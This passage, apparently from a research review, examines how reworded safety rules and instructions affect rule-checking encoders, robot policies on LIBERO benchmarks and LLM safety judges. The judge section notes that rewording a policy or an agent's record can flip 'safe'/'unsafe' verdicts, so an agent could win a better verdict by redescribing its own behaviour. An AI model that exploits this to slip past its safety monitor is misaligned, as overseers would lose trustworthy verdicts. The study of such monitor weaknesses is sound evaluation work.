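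BERT alone did not make agents reliable on commands that people had typed freely. In the put task, the averaged BERT agent succeeded with 49% of these commands, while an agent trained from scratch with typing noise succeeded with 56%. Each character in the noisy training commands had a 1% chance of being replaced by one from a neighbouring key, so roughly one in six commands as long as "Put a mug on the tray" would contain an error.

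The noise helped partly because people make such errors, as in "on tthe bed". But for the BERT agent with vision, it also raised the score with two synonyms from 47% to 70%, even though those commands contained no errors. Hill and colleagues think the extra layer had overfitted, or adapted too closely, to the exact template sentences. Typing errors change the word pieces that reach the layer, so it gets several slightly different inputs for the same command and relying on an exact match becomes less useful. However, the score with a synonym for the object alone fell from 93% to 88%.

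Even a perfect reader would not have scored 100%. People who carried out other people's typed commands did about as well as the best agents, although only five people were tested. Some of the synonyms were also inexact or wrong, such as "piano" for "keyboard" and "flower" for "switch". In the find task, at least 22 of the 80 replacement nouns were names the agent had already learned for other objects, such as "pen" for a pencil.

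BERT dates from 2018, and current encoders have learned from far more text, so their scores on these tests would probably be higher.

### Enforcing rules by similarity

Lou and colleagues used a pretrained encoder to predict violations as well as to inform the policy, so that training didn't require a correct cost function. After each step, a program describes the agent's situation in words. The encoder then computes an embedding $h_o$ of that description and an embedding $h_c$ of the rule, which a language model has already shortened. The predicted cost is

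$$\hat c=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \dfrac{h_c\cdot h_o}{\|h_c\|\,\|h_o\|}>T\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is at most 1. The threshold $T$ was 0.4 in the grid and 0.55 in the robot environment. If the rule forbids lava and the agent steps on lava, the two texts should be similar enough to count as a violation.

But a sentence allowing the agent to walk on lava would probably also be similar to that description, because both are about lava. Similarity can be used to detect violations here because each rule forbids one kind of hazard outright, so the system needs little more than the hazard's name. For a rule that allows two steps onto lava, the system would also need a way to count steps.

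Within these limits, the method worked well. The encoder, a small sentence model called all-MiniLM-L12-v2, caught 86.6% of violations before tuning and 98.0% afterwards. Of the steps it flagged, 87.4% were real violations before tuning and 89.8% afterwards. In some tasks, agents trained on its predictions committed fewer violations than agents trained on the true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that the false alarms made the agents more cautious. If so, the agents were safer partly because the encoder mistook safe steps for violations.

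Lou and colleagues then replaced the pretrained encoder with an LSTM trained in the same way to give similar embeddings to rules about the same hazard. The LSTM predicted costs very poorly, and the agent's training collapsed. When they supplied the true costs instead of the predicted ones, the agent with the LSTM performed very well.

An agent that gets the true penalties needs only a different embedding for each kind of rule. It can learn by trial and error that one embedding goes with penalties for lava and another with penalties for water, just as it could if the rules were arbitrary codes. With only 20 rules in each task, it doesn't need to understand the sentences.

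To predict the costs, the encoder has to recognise that a rule about lava is related to a description of an agent on lava. The LSTM was trained only on pairs of rules, so it couldn't learn this. Its failure shows that pretraining helps an encoder compare different kinds of text, but it doesn't show how well either encoder would handle a reworded rule.

### Negation in embeddings

Since Lou and colleagues published their method, tests of newer encoders have shown more precisely what similarity fails to capture. These tests used general sentences, questions and captions, not rules or instructions.

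Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared a sentence's similarity to a paraphrase with its similarity to its negation. For one sentence, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", eight of nine encoders gave the negation a higher similarity score than a paraphrase about a polar bear study, and the ninth gave both the same score. One encoder scored the negation at 0.94 and the paraphrase at 0.82.

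That example is worse than average. Over a test set of close paraphrases, eight newer encoders ranked the paraphrase above the negation 77% of the time, and two older ones did so 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the paraphrases differed from the original in small details, which could explain some of the errors.

A harder test combines negation with opposites. An equivalent task for rules would be to match "Do not stay close to lava" with "Stay far from lava" and not with "Do not stay far from lava". The test offers three candidates, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time. The two older encoders averaged 33%, and the eight newer ones averaged 59%. The best, built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, reached 82%, but two others built on language models scored only 55% and 59%. The encoder that Lou and colleagues used is a smaller relative of the two older ones,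 so it would probably do badly too.

Cao found that the embeddings contain more information about negation than these scores suggest. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension of the embedding. For each dimension $k$, Cao calculated $\bar v^k$, the average amount by which this term was larger for a sentence and its paraphrase than for the sentence and its negation. The dimension then got the weight

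$$w^k=\frac{e^{a\bar v^k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar v^i}}$$

where $a$ sets how strongly the weights favour dimensions that respond to negation. With weights learned from 1,000 examples of the harder test, the average of the eight newer encoders rose from 59% to 75%. The encoders themselves had not changed, so the information must already have been in the embeddings.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis for models that match images with captions by comparing embeddings. Adding "not" to a concept shifted its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, and the shifts were in similar directions for different concepts (average similarity 0.62), so the encoder does encode the word. But images with and without a concept had almost the same position along this shared direction (−0.017 and 0.008), so the negation in a caption does little to distinguish them.

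The choice of negative word also mattered. On a scale of how strongly a phrase signals negation, "not a" scored 0.65, "without a" 0.59, "lacking a" 0.55 and "no" 0.53. If this carries over to rules, rewording "do not enter water" as "no water" could weaken the signal even if a person would see no difference.

A policy that takes the embedding as input can learn to use any direction in it, including the one for negation, so it doesn't have to rely on similarity. But every rule in the toy grammar contains "not", which leaves the policy with no training signal to use the negation direction. Even with an excellent encoder, a policy trained on this grammar could treat "You may enter lava" much like a ban. To learn the difference, it would need training texts that allow something as well as texts that forbid it.

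### Numbers in embeddings

Limits are harder to judge by similarity than negation is. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 encoders questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number, for example 20% and 5%. An encoder passed if the correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's than the wrong answer's was. Lou and colleagues compare rules with descriptions in essentially the same way.

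The encoders were right 54% of the time on average, hardly better than guessing. With single-digit numbers, which are the most relevant to rules with limits from 0 to 5, the average was 56%. The best encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, scored 62.5%, while MiniLM-L6, a close relative of the encoder that Lou and colleagues used, scored 50.2%. Writing the numbers as words helped most encoders slightly.

The encoders were markedly better at questions that asked for a number above a threshold than at questions that asked for one below it. An encoder that always favoured the larger number would produce this pattern, although Deng and colleagues don't establish that this is the cause. Safety rules that say "more than five" and "fewer than five" might therefore not be equally reliable.

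Part of the difficulty is that the rest of the sentence obscures the number. Deng and colleagues embedded a sentence about a shareholder with each whole number from 1 to 1,000. The embeddings for neighbouring numbers were almost identical, and much more similar than the embeddings of the numbers alone. Shortening the questions to "Which number is above 200?" generally improved the scores. The limit in a long rule with a reason and a warning may therefore be harder to detect than the limit in a short rule.

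As with negation, the embeddings may contain the number even though similarity scores don't reflect it. Deng and colleagues also trained a linear formula to recover the number from each embedding, and measured its success with adjusted $R^2$. Ordinary $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Their adjusted values are all above 1, a sign that the adjustment broke down because the embeddings had more dimensions than there were test sentences.

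If the test used 300 sentences, undoing the adjustment gives an $R^2$ of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for 11 of the encoders and below 0 for the other two, including MiniLM-L6. This reverses Deng and colleagues' conclusion that numbers are easier to recover from the smaller encoders. It also suggests that a policy with a good encoder could learn to respond to limits if its training rewards it for telling them apart.

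### Fine-tuning on template text

Training can also change the encoder, so that similarity reflects more than the topic. Dong and colleagues trained BERT to embed each templated safety rule close to the recordings that broke it. Two rules about lava with different limits therefore needed different embeddings, at least where some recordings broke one rule but not the other.

In one example, the rule forbids touching lava more than eight times. The predicted cost was highest when the agent stepped on lava for the eighth time, one step before a violation. This is a single example from inside the training templates, but it suggests fine-tuning can make an encoder respond to limits.

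With further training, the encoder may adapt to the templates and lose some of what it knew about other wordings, so Hill and colleagues froze BERT. Their find task had only 80 template commands, and in 7 million episodes the agent received each one nearly 90,000 times. They expected BERT to overfit badly if its weights changed during this training. The extra layer on top of the frozen BERT showed signs of overfitting. In the find task, the score on synonyms was 70% with this layer and 77% with simple averaging.

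But a trained layer can also help. In the put task, Hill and colleagues found that it moved the nouns in the commands further apart, along with their synonyms. That could make it easier to match a synonym with the right noun, and may partly explain why the best agent on typed put commands had such a layer.

Dong and colleagues trained BERT further on their 200 or so rules, for 32 rounds with very small changes at each step. During policy training, they kept one copy fixed to predict costs and kept adjusting another, which supplied the rule's embedding to the policy. They adjusted the second copy with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole network. The small steps and the fixed copy may limit the damage.

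The paper compares three text encoders in the grid: a transformer with 25 million parameters, GPT-2 with 137 million and BERT with 110 million. It shows the results in a chart but doesn't discuss them. Because all the rules were templated, an encoder that had lost all knowledge of words outside the templates could still have ranked first.

Without training the agent further, an experimenter could check how fine-tuning changes BERT by embedding a set of template rules, their paraphrases and their near misses with the encoder before and after fine-tuning. If "Do not enter molten rock more than 2 times" is closest to the matching lava rule before fine-tuning but closer to a water rule afterwards, the encoder has lost knowledge that the agent would need.

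## What rewording does to robots that follow instructions

Researchers train many robot policies by fine-tuning a pretrained model on a very small set of instructions. Several teams have measured how well these policies perform on reworded instructions, but none of their studies test safety rules.

An older benchmark, ALFRED (2020), allows a simple version of this test. Its tasks are simulated household chores, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. About three people described each recorded demonstration in their own words, so a tester can check whether an agent does equally well with every description. Like the instructions people wrote from BabyAI videos, these descriptions aren't strict paraphrases.

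### One fixed sentence per task

Most of the newer studies use LIBERO, a 2023 set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Its four main suites have ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must use a description of position to pick the right one of two black bowls and put it on a plate. In LIBERO-Object, it puts a named grocery item in a basket. LIBERO-Goal has ten different tasks in a single scene, such as "turn on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate", and LIBERO-Long has longer tasks.

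The policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA usually starts from a model pretrained on large amounts of images and text, which probably included words like "hob" and "cooktop" many times. Researchers then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the LIBERO tasks, and every demonstration of a task is paired with the same instruction. The LIBERO-Goal training data used in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) contain 428 demonstrations but only ten distinct instructions.

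The usual test repeats those ten sentences exactly and changes only the objects' starting positions, by small amounts. This is even narrower than the in-template tests described earlier, which contain new combinations of words.

A policy can pass such a test by treating each sentence as an arbitrary code, but it will then fail on new wording. It can also pass by identifying the task from the scene and ignoring the sentence. Rewording then won't change its behaviour, so it will look robust.

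### Conflicting results

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies in *LIBERO-Plus*, changing one thing at a time, such as the camera position, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. Rewording lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, and OpenVLA fell 49.7 points, from 76.5% to 26.8%. They concluded that the policies were "largely insensitive" to wording, but this was true only in comparison with larger effects such as that of moving the camera, which lowered success by about 62 points on average.

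To find out why most policies lost less than that, Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger version of OpenVLA, with no instruction. Its success rate on LIBERO-Object stayed about the same. They also changed the instruction and the goal together, for example by asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where the robot had always been asked for the alphabet soup during training. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original item. They took this as evidence that the models tend to ignore instructions completely.

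OpenVLA lost 49.7 points when only the instructions changed, so at least one of the ten policies was not ignoring its instructions.

The results section of *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes "apparent stability" when instructions are reworded. On LIBERO-Goal, the *LIBERO PRO Webpage* shows that OpenVLA stayed at 98% with reworded instructions, π0 went from 92% to 93%, and π0.5 stayed at 97%. (π0 and π0.5 are VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence.) Scores collapsed when the objects moved or the task changed. When the objects in LIBERO-Goal moved, OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0% and π0.5 to 38%. The paper's introduction nevertheless says that policies show "severe sensitivity to even minimal instruction paraphrasing", and Li and colleagues cite the study for a collapse under rewording.

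Zhou and colleagues attribute the stability to memorised movements. When they replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with "xxx", the robot still picked up the salad dressing. This explanation fits that task, which belongs to LIBERO-Object, but it doesn't fit LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks start from the same scene. A policy that ignored the text there would do the right task about once in ten tries, so the policies that scored 92% or more on reworded Goal instructions must have been using the text.

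### LIBERO-Para

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used LIBERO-Goal in *LIBERO-Para* for this reason. They wrote 4,092 rewordings of its ten instructions, in 43 types, and gave them to policies trained only on the original wording. Each type combines a way of naming the object with a way of phrasing the request. The object can keep its name, gain a word ("gas stove") or get a new name ("cooktop"). The request can use another verb, become longer, turn into a polite question, or shrink to a hint such as "The stove is still off".

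The table shows success rates in percent. The "object name kept" column includes sentences with an extra word.

| Policy | Training sentence | All rewordings | Object name kept | Object renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 89.4 | 63.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 88.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal tasks | 97.9 | 64.7 | 90.0 | 41.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four times as many tasks | 96.1 | 63.7 | 90.4 | 39.4 |
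| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 80.2 | 46.1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 66.2 | 29.1 |
| π0.5, pretrained part frozen | 78.6 | 39.1 | 50.0 | 30.2 |

The policies lost between 22.8 and 51.9 points, and new names for objects caused most of the loss. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because a tabletop robot has few kinds of movement and each object allows only some of them. A policy that recognises "stove" can guess that it should turn the stove on, whatever verb the instruction uses. The training data also tend to use a single name for each object.

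Training on more tasks didn't help, presumably because each extra task also came with one fixed sentence. Freezing the pretrained part didn't help either, although it should have protected what the model had learned about words like "cooktop". The frozen version of π0.5 did worse even on the training sentences, and it succeeded half as often when the wording changed.

In most failures, the robot misidentified the task and headed somewhere else, rather than attempting the right task and fumbling it. For each task, Kim and colleagues averaged the arm's paths in successful runs and measured how far each failed run strayed from that average. They counted a failed run as a planning failure if it strayed further than any successful one. Depending on the policy, 80% to 96% of failures were planning failures.

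The overall losses are partly due to how difficult the sentences are. By Yin and Zhang's count, 2,963 of the 4,092 sentences (72%) change both the action and the object. Some are not paraphrases by the strict definition used here. "Is the stove heating up?" may call for an answer rather than an action, and "Carefully turn on the stove" adds a requirement. Average success was 82.7% when the request kept its original form and about 48% for questions and hints. Some of that drop may come from sentences that could reasonably be read as something other than commands.

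### Similar standard scores, different losses

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran the LIBERO-Para sentences three times on each of six policies, two of which Kim and colleagues also tested. π0.5 scored 71.3% in one study and 71.4% in the other, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored 75.7% and 76.0%. The losses on LIBERO-Para are therefore repeatable for at least these two policies.

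On the standard LIBERO tasks, the six policies scored between 96.5% and 98.1%, a spread of 1.58 points. On the reworded instructions, they scored between 51.2% and 82.2%, a spread of 31.08 points. Only three of the six evaluations met the team's criteria for following the official set-up, but the contrast was similar among those three, with spreads of 1.36 points on the standard tasks and 23.10 on the reworded instructions. FastWAM, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change, had the largest loss, even though its standard score of 96.55% was almost the same as π0.5's 96.52%. On the reworded instructions, FastWAM scored 20 points lower than π0.5.

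The scores and ranking also depended on which benchmark's rewording was used. The six policies averaged 84.3% with the LIBERO-Plus wording and 70.9% with LIBERO-Para's. Cosmos Policy ranked second on LIBERO-Plus but fifth on LIBERO-Para. One reason may be that LIBERO-Plus covers all four suites, including those where a policy can work out the task from the scene.

### Instruction reliance

Li and colleagues explain much of the disagreement by measuring how much each policy needs its instruction in the first place. In their wrong-instruction test, the robot gets the training sentence of another task from the same suite, but the scene and the definition of success stay the same. If the robot still succeeds, it didn't need the instruction. Instruction reliance is the share of success that disappears:

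$$\text{reliance}=\frac{p_{\text{correct}}-p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{correct}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the success rate with the correct instruction and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is the rate with the wrong one. On LIBERO-Spatial, the original OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6% of trials with the correct instruction and 2.4% with the wrong one, so its reliance was (85.6 − 2.4)/85.6, or 97%.

A wrong instruction avoids the odd reactions that an empty one can cause. But it can also send the robot to the wrong object, so the measure is an upper limit on how much the policy needs the instruction.

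Li and colleagues measured reliance and the effect of a paraphrase for three policies on all four suites. These are six of the twelve combinations:

| Policy | Suite | Instruction reliance | Change in success from one paraphrase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 97% | −38.0 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 100% | −36.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100% | −10.4 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 100% | −7.2 |
| π0.5 | Object | 67% | +1.0 |
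| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 2% | No clear change |

Paraphrasing the instruction lowered success only where the policy relied heavily on it. At least 97% of OpenVLA's success on every suite depended on the instruction, and it lost 15.6 to 38.0 points when the instruction was paraphrased. The two stronger policies had a clear loss only on LIBERO-Goal, where all three policies scored 0 with the wrong instruction. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT fetched the task's original target 96% of the time even when the instruction named a different item. The finding that VLAs ignore language therefore holds for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object but not on LIBERO-Goal.

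Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. If a policy succeeds almost as often with the wrong instruction as with the correct one, a paraphrase can't lower its success rate much unless the paraphrase misleads it more than the wrong instruction does. But a policy that depends on the instruction won't necessarily do worse with a paraphrase. π0.5 relied on the instruction for two-thirds of its success on LIBERO-Object, yet a paraphrase made no clear difference there.

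For a fair comparison of policies, the loss from rewording should be measured as a share of the success that depends on the instruction, much like the surviving share for rules. OpenVLA's success on LIBERO-Spatial fell from 85.6% to 47.6% with a paraphrase and was 2.4% with the wrong instruction, so its surviving share is (47.6 − 2.4)/(85.6 − 2.4), or 54%. On LIBERO-Goal, the surviving share was about 90% for OpenVLA-OFT and 93% for π0.5. Both policies relied on their instructions there and followed most of the rewordings. It isn't clear why OpenVLA-OFT did so much better than OpenVLA, because it also had a wrist camera and information about its arm's position.

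OpenVLA-OFT lost 10.4 points on LIBERO-Goal in Li and colleagues' study and 33.2 in Kim and colleagues' study. Reliance can't explain the difference, because both studies used the same suite. Li and colleagues point out that their paraphrases kept every object's name. When the LIBERO-Para sentences also kept the object's name, OpenVLA-OFT scored 90.0%, only 7.9 points below its score on the training sentences. In the same comparison, π0.5 lost 9.1 points on LIBERO-Para and 7.2 in Li and colleagues' study. The two studies roughly agree when the paraphrases keep the object names.

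LIBERO-PRO reports that OpenVLA scored 98% on LIBERO-Goal, but the published score for the original OpenVLA is about 79%, so Zhou and colleagues probably tested OpenVLA-OFT. If so, three studies of the same policy on the same ten tasks found losses of about 0, 10 and 33 points, most likely because some reworded the instructions more heavily than others.

Changes to sentence structure hurt the original OpenVLA most on LIBERO-Spatial, lowering its performance by 48.0 points, compared with 28.8 for typing errors and unusual capital letters and 14.8 for synonyms. The drop tended to be larger the less a paraphrase resembled the training sentence, but it had no correlation (0.00) with whether the human reader had judged the paraphrase faithful. OpenVLA seems to have reacted much more to how familiar a sentence looked than to what it meant.

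### One changed phrase

Changing a single word or phrase can also greatly change how often a robot succeeds. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found that π0.5 turned on a LIBERO stove in 100% of trials when told to "switch on the stove" but in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". This may be because "hot plate" contains "plate", the name of another object common in LIBERO scenes.

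In another comparison, "fire up the stove" worked in 100% of trials and "turn on the stove" in 6%, even though "turn on the stove" is one of the ten LIBERO-Goal training sentences. π0.5 averages about 97% on those ten tasks, which is too high for any one of them to score 6%, so the 6% presumably comes from a different scene. A wording that works in one scene may therefore fail in another.

π0 was just as erratic on a different set of simulated tasks. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised its success by 44 points. Adding the word "purple" to a request about an eggplant raised success by 61 points in one task and lowered it by 30 in another. This version of π0 had already trained on reworded instructions, a remedy that reduces such losses but evidently doesn't remove them.

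Watts and Cui searched for extreme cases, so these numbers don't measure the effect of a typical rewording. A language model picked out promising phrases from earlier results, and they kept only the differences that passed a significance test. They didn't correct for the number of tests, and with 426 pairs of phrases for π0.5, about 21 would pass by chance. A difference of 98 points over 50 trials per phrase can't be chance, but some of the smaller differences could be.

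The pass rates are more informative. Among tasks that π0.5 had been fine-tuned on, 44% of the pairs showed a significant difference of at least 18 points, compared with 5% among other tasks, which is about what chance would produce. Deliberately convoluted instructions reduced success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuned tasks, but on the others the policy scored about 50% whatever the wording. Watts and Cui suggest that π0.5 responds to language only where it was trained to. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding, since a policy that hardly uses the instruction can't do much worse when the wording changes.

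Some failures that looked like an inability to do the task came from the wording of the instruction. On 12 tasks that Watts and Cui set aside for testing, π0 did 21 points worse when the instruction contained nouns missing from its training data. With the best wording they found for each task, this difference shrank to 3 points.

### Robots directed by frontier language models

The results are very different when a general-purpose AI model controls the robot. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes AMP1, a system built at Apple. In AMP1, a model such as Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Opus 5.5 receives camera images, writes code to move the arm, checks the result and chooses the next step. The model gets no demonstrations and no practice on the tasks.

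RoboLab-120 is a simulated benchmark with 120 tasks. Each task has a default instruction, a vague one that leaves out the names or features of objects, and a specific one that includes them. With Gemini 4 Argon, AMP1 succeeded in 85.6% of trials with the default instructions, 84.0% with the vague ones and 87.1% with the specific ones. Across seven models, success rates for the best and worst of the three versions differed by 0.9 to 4.5 percentage points.

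Most policies trained on robot data varied much more. With vague instructions, π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.2%, and that of FLUX 3 Action, which like FastWAM learns to predict the scene, fell from 42.9% to 28.4%. As a share of the default success rate, the spread was 1.9% to 6.4% for AMP1, while the median for the 12 other policies was 42%. One of those, BiMind v0.5, had a spread of only 6.1%, so a policy trained on robot data can be stable too.

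AMP1 was stable even when its success rate was low. With Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, it succeeded in only 35.2% of trials with the default instructions, but the spread was just 0.9 points. AMP1 probably wasn't ignoring the text the way OpenVLA-OFT did on LIBERO-Object, because it hadn't been trained on the tasks and so had no memorised movements to repeat. Testing it with wrong instructions would show whether it was using the text.

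The three versions of an instruction differ in how much detail they give, so they are not strict paraphrases. If the default is "Put the banana in the bowl", a vague version might be "Put the fruit away". A robot that puts the banana in a basket has followed the vague version but failed the task. The drops for π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action therefore combine the effects of unfamiliar wording and missing information. AMP1 filled in the missing details correctly, which is in one way more impressive than succeeding with paraphrases. But its result doesn't show how it would respond to thousands of strict paraphrases like those in LIBERO-Para, or to pairs that a search like Watts and Cui's would find.

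AMP1 is also slow. In trials on real robots, it took an average of 280 seconds to complete a task, including 211 seconds of reasoning. For now, many robots will therefore continue to run on faster policies that may be sensitive to wording.

### What carries over to safety rules

The LIBERO results make it less likely that a pretrained encoder will be enough to handle reworded rules. VLAs build on much larger and newer models than BERT, and many still failed on "cooktop" after fine-tuning on a few fixed sentences. An agent trained on rules about "lava" could fail on "molten rock" in the same way.

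The findings about reliance support testing agents with a wrong rule as well as a paraphrased one. LIBERO-Goal is a good model for the maps in such a test because all ten of its instructions share one scene.

The sizes of these losses, including the 38-point drop in success on instructions, can't be used to predict how many violations a reworded rule would cause, because an agent that misreads a rule can still complete its task.

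The sentences also differ in content. None of the forty standard LIBERO instructions contains a negation, an exception or a numerical limit. The closest case in these studies is a real-robot task for AMP1, "Put all the tools except the hammer in the right bin". AMP1 with Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in nine of nine trials, π0.5 in three and FLUX 3 Action in two. The two weaker policies sometimes picked up the hammer, although they may have failed for other reasons too. This is still an instruction rather than a safety rule, because the exception is part of the task, so a robot that moves the hammer has failed the task. Bagherieh and colleagues also tried only one wording.

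AMP1's ability to fill in missing details may not help with vague rules, since the scene seldom shows what a rule leaves out. AMP1 had a related problem on LIBERO-Goal tasks, where it often judged a task complete when the checking program marked it as failed. For example, the instruction to push a plate to the front of the stove doesn't define which side is the front. A policy fine-tuned on successful demonstrations can learn the program's definition from them, but a model that has only the instruction has to guess. It would also have to guess how far away to stay under a rule such as "keep away from the lava".

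VLAs would also need different training data to learn rules. They learn by copying demonstrations, and a single demonstration can't show that something is forbidden. Trainers would need demonstrations of the same task in the same scene with and without the rule, with the robot touching the stove only in those without it.

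## What happens when language models read reworded rules

A general-purpose language model can receive a safety rule in its prompt, so it needs no demonstrations of the rule or training on a template grammar. Researchers have tested how such models read reworded rules mainly by using them as judges. A judge gets a written policy and a record of what another AI agent did, and it answers "safe" or "unsafe". Benchmark builders treat these verdicts as correct, and companies use the results to compare agents or decide which ones to deploy. A judge that misreads a reworded rule may therefore approve an agent that broke it.

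A tester can reword either the rule or the record. Suppose the rule is "Do not step onto water more than 2 times" and the record says "The agent stepped onto water three times." The tester can change the rule to "Two steps onto water is the limit" or the record to "Three of the agent's steps were onto water." The verdict should be "unsafe" in every case. If rewording the rule changes the verdict, an agent's safety score depends on who wrote the policy. If rewording the record changes it, an agent could get a better verdict by describing the same behaviour differently.

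### Separating rewording from noise

Weng and colleagues reworded a policy that lists six kinds of behaviour that make a record unsafe, such as helping with fraud or sharing user data beyond what the user authorised. The policy therefore consists of rules rather than instructions. Five language models judged records from two collections, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. Four were small, cheap models of the kind companies use for automated checks: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The fifth was GPT-5.6-sol, its family's flagship. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 records, and the others judged 200 or 300.

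The policy was reworded in five ways. The annotators had certified three of them (changed syntax, synonyms and moved exceptions) as equivalent, while the other two should change the meaning slightly. One weakens "must not" to "should avoid". The other describes safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour, which can make "safe" the default verdict when the evidence is unclear.

Judges sometimes give different verdicts on exactly the same prompt, even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove most of the randomness. Weng and colleagues therefore ran every original prompt three times and measured how often two of the runs disagreed. They subtracted this from the flip rate to get the excess flip rate of a rewording $T$:

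$$\Delta_{\text{flip}}(T)=P_{\text{flip}}(T)-P_{\text{jitter}}$$

$P_{\text{flip}}(T)$ is the share of verdicts that change when $T$ replaces the original policy, and $P_{\text{jitter}}$ is the share that change when the original policy is rerun unchanged. Subtracting $P_{\text{jitter}}$ matters a lot for GPT-5.4-mini. Each equivalent rewording flipped 7% to 9% of its verdicts, which would have made it look like the least stable judge. But 6.8% of its verdicts also changed in the reruns, so the excess was only about 1 percentage point.

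The subtraction may remove slightly too much. Weng and colleagues seem to have compared each reworded run with the majority verdict of the three original runs, which varies less than a single run. If a judge calls a record unsafe in 90% of runs, whatever the wording, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with a majority of three only about 12% of the time. The excess flip rate for this record would be about −6 points even though rewording has no effect. For a judge whose reruns disagree 6% of the time overall, the error could be up to 3 points, so a small negative excess doesn't rule out a small real effect.

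### Equivalent rewordings and changes of strictness

Weng and colleagues also wrote a strict and a lenient version of the whole policy, covering the same six kinds of behaviour. The strict version uses phrases like "must not" and "no exceptions" and instructs the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient version uses "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly" and instructs the judge to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. Each judge applied both versions to the same 200 ASSEBench records.

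The table shows the results in percent. The columns from "syntax" to "safe-first order" show excess flip rates, and the last column shows the plain flip rate.

| Judge | Reruns that disagree | Syntax | Synonyms | Moved exceptions | These three combined | "Should avoid" | Safe-first order | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 61.5 |
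| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 3.0 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 59.0 |

For three of the four small judges, the combined excess from equivalent rewordings was larger than chance would explain. Only Gemini's was above 5%, the threshold Weng and colleagues had set in advance for practical importance. They report 9.1% as the largest excess, from moving the exceptions in DeepSeek's policy, but Gemini's excess from changed syntax was higher, at 10.4%.

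Gemini's figures also leave out many answers that a program couldn't read as a verdict. Counting the unreadable answers to reworded policies as flips would raise Gemini's combined excess from 7.6% to 26.6%.

In one of the flips, an agent had found public health information online and republished it, and human annotators had labelled the record safe. DeepSeek also called it safe in all three runs under the original policy, and again when the policy's syntax changed. When synonyms replaced some of the policy's words or its exceptions were moved, DeepSeek called the same record unsafe, because the agent hadn't checked whether it was allowed to republish the text.

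The excess flip rate measures how stable verdicts are, not how accurate, and a flip can also correct a mistake. In another case, a judge rated an agent's proper refusal of an illegal request unsafe in every run with the original policy. Moving an exception that had nothing to do with the case changed the verdict to "safe", the correct answer.

### Whether judges react equally to both kinds of change

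The strict-to-lenient results don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength" and can't tell them apart. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one flipped between 31% and 66% of verdicts, after subtracting the rate at which reruns disagreed. For each of the four small judges, that is at least three times the figure for its most disruptive equivalent rewording, measured the same way, and for GPT-5.4-mini it is about 20 times. Across all five judges, 515 of the 516 flips went in the same direction, from "unsafe" under the strict policy to "safe" under the lenient one.

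But that comparison sets a small edit against a very large one, since the strict and lenient policies differ in every clause and give opposite advice about doubtful cases. It is fairer to compare the equivalent rewordings with the two that change the meaning slightly, and that comparison supports the claim better. Gemini's excess was 6.1% and 9.7% for the slight changes and 7.6% for the equivalent rewordings combined. Claude Haiku reacted about as strongly to moved exceptions (6.4%) as to the safe-first order (6.8%), and DeepSeek reacted more strongly to moved exceptions than to either slight change in meaning.

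Even so, these slight changes shouldn't necessarily alter many of a judge's verdicts. If an agent has plainly helped someone commit fraud, the verdict should be "unsafe" whether the policy says "must not" or "should avoid". Annotators also said that some of these rewrites left the meaning unchanged. A low flip rate may therefore be correct and doesn't show that the judge failed to detect the difference.

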